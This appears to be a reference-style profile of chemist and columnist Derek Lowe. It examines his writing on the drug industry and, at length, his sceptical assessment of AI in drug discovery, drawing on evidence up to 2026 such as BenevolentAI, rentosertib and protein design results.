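Lowe's *Chemistry World* column covers a wider range of topics than his blog's subject would suggest. He has written it since before 2015 and was still publishing new columns in 2026. Its subjects have included room temperature, flower gardens, contaminated fentanyl in Argentina, women in clinical trials, his own government's approach to truth and whether science will ever end. He writes about many of these as an educated observer with no special authority.

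Lowe knows far more about the drug industry, but he also has a stake in it, because drug companies pay his salary. Some of his columns defend them. He has argued that the idea of companies profiteering from academic discoveries doesn't hold up under much scrutiny, and in an early Chemistry World column he tried to dispel myths about "me-too" drugs, new medicines that closely resemble existing ones.

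Some of his other pieces are less comfortable for his employers. Lowe wrote that the pricing model of Martin Shkreli, notorious for increasing the price of an old medicine, raised awkward questions for the whole industry. Shkreli was an easy target, but in a later *Chemistry World* column Lowe argued more generally that the way drug markets work and the high cost of failure can tempt companies into bad pricing. In another, listed by *Chemistry World*, he said that companies should be more open with their trial data. He also questioned whether the antibiotic Recarbrio had met the usual standards when American regulators approved it in 2019. A spokesman for the industry would be unlikely to choose these subjects, but they don't rule out a subtler bias, such as accepting the industry's explanation of its costs more readily than an outsider would.

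Lowe's formal honours are respectable but modest. Hendrix, his old college, gave him the Odyssey Medal, which reflects its pride in a former student more than his rank among chemists. In 2010 he was on the editorial board of *ACS Medicinal Chemistry Letters* and the advisory board of *Chemical & Engineering News*, the American Chemical Society's news magazine. He may have left either post since then, and HBG Academic's biography says only that he "has served" on the magazine's board. *The Chemistry Book* (2016), his history of chemistry in 250 milestones, is for general readers.

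How other people use his work is better evidence. Reporters treated him as the authority on the BuzzFeed list within hours. Chemists take his technical objections seriously. Wagen called Lowe's concerns "fair" in a discussion of a new way to find drug candidates using very large collections of DNA-tagged compounds. Lowe had noted that its developers tested it on targets that were already fairly easy to drug, so it might not help much where chemists need it most. Wagen still saw promise in the method, chiefly because it could pick out compounds outside the original collection at much lower cost, but thought it would take years to establish its real value.

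Some scientists started writing partly because of Lowe. In *Two Decades!* (2026), a post on his blog Omics! Omics!, the computational biologist Keith Robison recalls starting the blog in October 2006, just as Millennium Pharmaceuticals was laying him off. He had admired several blogs, Lowe's "especially". He also wanted to advertise his skills, and thought a future employer would find it harder to stop an existing blog than to refuse permission for a new one. He was still posting 20 years later and had passed 1,000 posts.

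In his Chemistry World column *Being wrong is almost inevitable*, Lowe says that for more than 20 years he has constantly risked looking a fool. He distinguishes this risk from angry readers and threats of lawsuits.

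## Lowe's judgments on artificial intelligence in drug discovery

Before he had a job in the industry, Lowe had already heard that computers would soon design drugs. He thinks they probably will eventually, but he doubts that this would help as much as people expect, because a better molecule still fails if it is aimed at the wrong target.

### From the 1981 *Fortune* cover to AlphaFold

In *The Dose in the Machine* (2025), a WIRED article about whether a new generation of AI-designed drugs was about to arrive, Lowe recalled a 1981 *Fortune* cover that billed designing drugs by computer as the next industrial revolution. He was an undergraduate at the time.

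When Lowe joined Schering-Plough in 1989, the company had a room of graphics workstations with a sign on the door reading CADD, for computer-assisted drug design. Some medicinal chemists down the hall put up their own sign reading BADD, for "brain-assisted" drug design. Lowe loved new technology but was wary of CADD, because in graduate school he had watched modelling software settle on structures that were obviously wrong.

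In *Tantalising technology*, Lowe (2015) wrote that the field's biggest public relations problem was that "it always looks like it's just about to work". His earliest example was Cyrus Levinthal, who in 1964 was apparently the first to display a protein's three-dimensional structure on a computer screen. Levinthal hoped to use the computer to search for drugs that fit proteins, and soon found this much harder than it looked. But Lowe thought it was also a mistake to conclude that the methods would never work. They had improved greatly since 1989, and he suspected that the booms and busts would one day look like "tiny wiggles in an ascending line".

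In a 2019 column for Chemistry World, Lowe gave a chemical reason for the slow progress. A protein's pocket usually contains water, and a drug molecule has to push some of it out. Displacing a single water molecule can strengthen the binding, or weaken it enough to make a potent compound inactive. A small error in how a program handles the water can therefore make its prediction about the drug completely wrong. Simulating the protein in motion may help, but an inaccurate simulation "gives you new chances to be deceived 30 times a second". Lowe saw no fundamental reason why such calculations couldn't work, and suggested being "a long-term optimist and a short-term pessimist".

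The next year Google DeepMind's AlphaFold greatly improved the prediction of protein structures. In his column "The law of conservation of data", Lowe called the results "eerily accurate" and pointed out that AlphaFold had produced them by finding patterns in the large, reliable collection of structures that researchers had spent decades measuring, not by solving the physics. His "law" is that nobody can get more out of data than was there to start with. He thought choosing new targets would be much harder than predicting structures because disease biology has no comparable collection, and researchers don't even know where some of the gaps are.

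The law is less restrictive than it sounds. AI can find patterns that people have missed, as Lowe himself says, and it can help plan experiments that produce new data. The law does explain why success with protein structures does not necessarily carry over to diseases.

Lowe made a similar complaint about software that plans how to synthesise a molecule, saying it suffered from biased and incomplete datasets. He was more willing to accept AI help with reading scientific papers, since nobody can get through all the ones worth reading.

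### Faster design and better success rates

In two blog posts, "Objections to (Some) Drug Discovery AI" (2018) and the later "AI and Drug Discovery: Attacking the Right Problems", Lowe set out his central argument that it is easier to build a model than to train it on a measurement that predicts what will happen in patients. For example, a program that predicts very accurately which compounds kill cancer cells in a dish would just find the wrong compounds faster if that is a poor guide to which compounds shrink tumours in people.

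A more predictive laboratory test can help as much as scoring 100 times as many compounds. Suppose a team tests 100 compounds and picks the one with the best score, and the scores have a correlation of 0.4 with how well the compounds would do in patients (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). If both follow a bell curve, the chosen compound will on average do about 1.0 standard deviation better in patients than a typical one. Using software to score 10,000 compounds would raise that to about 1.5, but so would using a test with a correlation of 0.6 on the original 100.

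The same applies to whole drug projects. At a 10% success rate, ten drugs enter trials for each one approved. Using AI to halve the time needed to design them wouldn't change that number, but using it to raise the success rate to 20% would reduce the number to five.

Speeding up design also leaves most of the timeline unchanged. Kazimi (2026), who runs the drug company Nimbus Therapeutics and is enthusiastic about AI, writes in *Evolving Drug Discovery* that discovery takes the first four years of a decade or more of research and development. If the whole process takes 12 years, instant discovery would still leave eight.

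According to Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, only 6.7% of drugs entering Phase 1 between 2014 and 2023 could expect approval. The main obstacle was Phase 2, where only 28% of drugs got through. Doubling that rate alone would raise the overall figure to about 13%. Choosing better targets would do the most to raise the Phase 2 rate, because Phase 2 is usually the first real test of a target.

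The number of drugs per approval leaves out two ways that faster design could help. First, companies could try more drugs. At a 10% success rate, twenty drugs should give two approvals, compared with one from ten drugs, if someone pays for the extra trials and finds the patients. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, doubts that the system can absorb the extra drugs, and compares AI-designed drugs to sports cars queuing at a slow toll booth. He reports that the biotech investor Bruce Booth, who describes himself as a believer in AI for biology, also expects an abundance of candidates to worsen the industry's productivity problems.

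Second, failures differ in cost. Infinite Regress, responding to Lowe's July 2026 post on failure rates, pointed out that a company can't aim both to fail fast and to fail rarely. A company that tests many risky ideas cheaply might have a very low success rate and still do well. This approach helps only if the bad drugs fail before the company pays for a large Phase 3 trial.

### BenevolentAI

BenevolentAI, a London company, used AI to search scientific papers and other data for new drug targets, and once claimed to have built a "bioscience machine brain". In April 2023 it announced that its eczema cream had failed to reduce itching and inflammation in a Phase 2 trial. The next month it said it would cut 180 jobs.

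Lowe wrote on his blog that no existing AI system could "mitigate clinical failure risks due to target choice or toxicology". *Machine brains and their discontents*, an essay in the newsletter The Century of Biology, quoted the line and described how quickly it spread among people in biotech, many of whom were tired of inflated promises.

The failed trial alone is weak evidence for Lowe's claim, because even if AI had doubled the success rate to 20%, four out of five AI-discovered drugs would still fail. The stronger evidence in 2023 was that nobody could point to a group of AI-discovered drugs that had done better than usual.

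BenevolentAI's software also helped researchers choose a treatment that worked, which complicates the claim. Early in 2020 the company's scientists used it to identify baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Large trials later found that the drug reduced deaths, and the FDA approved it for hospitalised adults in 2022. Doctors already knew a lot about its safety, so this was much easier than inventing a drug, and one good choice doesn't establish a higher success rate.

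The Century of Biology answered Lowe by distinguishing companies that look for targets from those that improve ways of acting on them. It largely agreed with him about target choice but argued that AI was already helping the second group. Its main example was Dyno Therapeutics, which uses AI to redesign the viral shells that carry gene therapies into cells. Dyno had reported a shell that reached the central nervous system of monkeys and other primates 100 times as well as a standard one. The company had first measured a very large number of variants, which gave its models suitable data to learn from.

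BenevolentAI left the Amsterdam stock exchange in March 2025 and then merged with another company, according to Fortune (2025). Two other AI drug companies, Recursion and Exscientia, had merged the year before, and in May 2025 Recursion shelved three of its drugs. A spokesperson called the decision "data-driven" and said the industry's 90% failure rate was unacceptable, which Lowe would agree with. Companies drop drugs and run short of money for many reasons, so these events are weaker evidence about the technology than about the business.

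### Hassabis, Amodei and the end of disease

Lowe has never dismissed AI altogether. In Chemistry World's *Robots queuing up to fail*, he wrote that claims of an AI revolution in drug discovery were missing the biggest problem, but that some of the advances might prove to be great progress. In a late 2024 column for the magazine, *Large language models are great, but they don’t speak to me*, he said that year's Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry, both awarded for work on machine learning, were all well deserved. He also mentioned his reputation as an AI sceptic, which he suspects is the default for anyone who reads press releases to the end.

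One of those prizewinners, Demis Hassabis, leads both Google DeepMind and its sister company for drug discovery, Isomorphic Labs. In April 2025 he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI might end all disease within about a decade. Lowe reacted with exasperation on his blog. Lowe had praised the prizewinners' work on predicting the shapes of proteins, but most failures in clinical trials have little to do with those shapes.

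Hassabis's optimism rests largely on AlphaFold, which predicted about 200 million protein structures in roughly a year. Working out one structure could take a researcher years, and experts had considered the problem extremely hard. If drug design speeds up similarly, he expects work that now takes years to take months or weeks.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a broader case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, predicting that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He meant AI that does a biologist's whole job, including choosing the questions and directing the experiments. He argued that much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, such as new ways to measure or edit cells, and that many capable AI systems could make such discoveries far more often. He also thought that trials are slow partly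 because many drugs barely work, and that a drug with a large effect can be shown to work quickly because detecting the effect doesn't take a large trial.

This answers Lowe better than faster design would, because it predicts a higher success rate. There is also evidence that better target choice can raise the rate. Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics linked the target to the disease. More capable AI might find other such clues, or learn to predict side effects that researchers now discover only in patients.

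The main disagreement is about where the missing knowledge will come from. Transformer, an AI newsletter, accepts that superhuman AI could improve every researcher's work, but argues that it can't simulate how a disease progresses if nobody has fully recorded this in a living body. Biologists have no equations for a patient comparable to those weather forecasters have for the atmosphere. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* responds to an interview in which, it argues, Amodei conflated the success rate of trials with their speed. It adds that AI needs rich data from people, especially from small early studies, before it can produce much better drugs. AI could help design those studies, but people would still have to take the drugs and wait for the results.

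Lowe had made a related point years earlier to Andy Grove, the former head of Intel, who thought that drug companies should learn from the rapid progress of computer chips. Lowe replied that people designed chips and know the rules they work by, whereas biology is the product of billions of years of evolution. Kazimi repeated this answer approvingly in a July 2026 article about how useful AI had become at his company.

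Hassabis has since stopped short of repeating the deadline. Song reported in *‘Solve all diseases,’ you say?* that he spoke of "one day solving all disease" at Google's developer conference in May 2026. Lowe's view of the central problem doesn't seem to have changed much. In his July 2026 post, he described asking audiences to imagine a car industry in which 91% of new designs "proved unable to roll out of the factory". Carmakers also abandon plenty of designs, but they can find most of the faults in simulations and prototypes, while drug companies find many of theirs in patients.

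### The evidence in 2026

AI was speeding up early research by 2026. Kazimi reports that a team at Nimbus built a custom model in nine days to predict how readily its molecules pick up or lose a proton. The team used the model to fix a problem with hERG, a channel in heart cells. Drugs that block hERG can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. In another project, AI coding agents helped rewrite a large program in about a week, a job that might previously have taken months. The hERG example shows that AI can help with some kinds of toxicity, although chemists already knew about this one and had ways to test for it. Lowe's 2023 claim was about clinical failures, many of which come from effects that nobody knew to look for.

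In August, *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* published a review by Andreas Bender and colleagues on what AI does well in drug research. Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), by one of the co-authors, explains its conclusions. AI performs especially well when several conditions hold, including having enough observations to learn from. Drug data often fall short in other ways too. People can usually agree on whether a photograph shows a cat, but whether a compound is toxic depends on the dose, species and length of treatment. The review supports Lowe's explanation of why progress has been uneven. It doesn't measure whether AI-discovered drugs succeed more often in patients, and better data could change this assessment.

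The most direct test of Lowe's 2023 claim is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. In a 12-week Phase 2 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each of these two groups had fewer than 20 patients, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

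Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial on 9 September 2026, according to its announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Reaching Phase 3 is an achievement, because most drugs don't, but by Norstella's figures a drug at that stage has only about a 51% chance of approval. A week later, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) wrote in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that rhetoric was no substitute for results.

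In November OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, a job that usually requires specialised biology models. Specialised models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests showed signs of binding across five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a *Nature* report. At that rate, a laboratory testing 20 designs has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds.

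This 11% is unrelated to the roughly 10% of drugs that succeed in trials. A protein that binds its target is at about the stage of a hit, before anyone knows whether it has a useful effect in cells, survives in the body or provokes the immune system. People also chose the targets before the experiment began. The result therefore shows progress on the part of drug discovery that Lowe already expected computers to improve, but the experiment did not test whether fewer drugs would fail in trials.

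Isomorphic Labs, the company with the most direct claim to AlphaFold's success, had no drug in human trials as of January 2026. Its president, Max Jaderberg, told Fortune (2026) that "it's humbling when rubber meets the road". Fiona Marshall, head of biomedical research at Novartis, where Lowe works, suggested in the same article that AI could eventually take five years off discovery but couldn't bypass human safety trials.

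An approval for rentosertib wouldn't settle whether AI improves a drug's chance of success. If ten AI-discovered drugs enter trials and each has the usual 10% chance of approval, there is a 65% chance that at least one is approved. If AI has doubled the success rate to 20%, that chance is 89%. A first approval is likely either way, so it would be weak evidence for either rate. Distinguishing 20% from 10% with reasonable confidence would take about 85 drugs, each followed until it was approved or failed.
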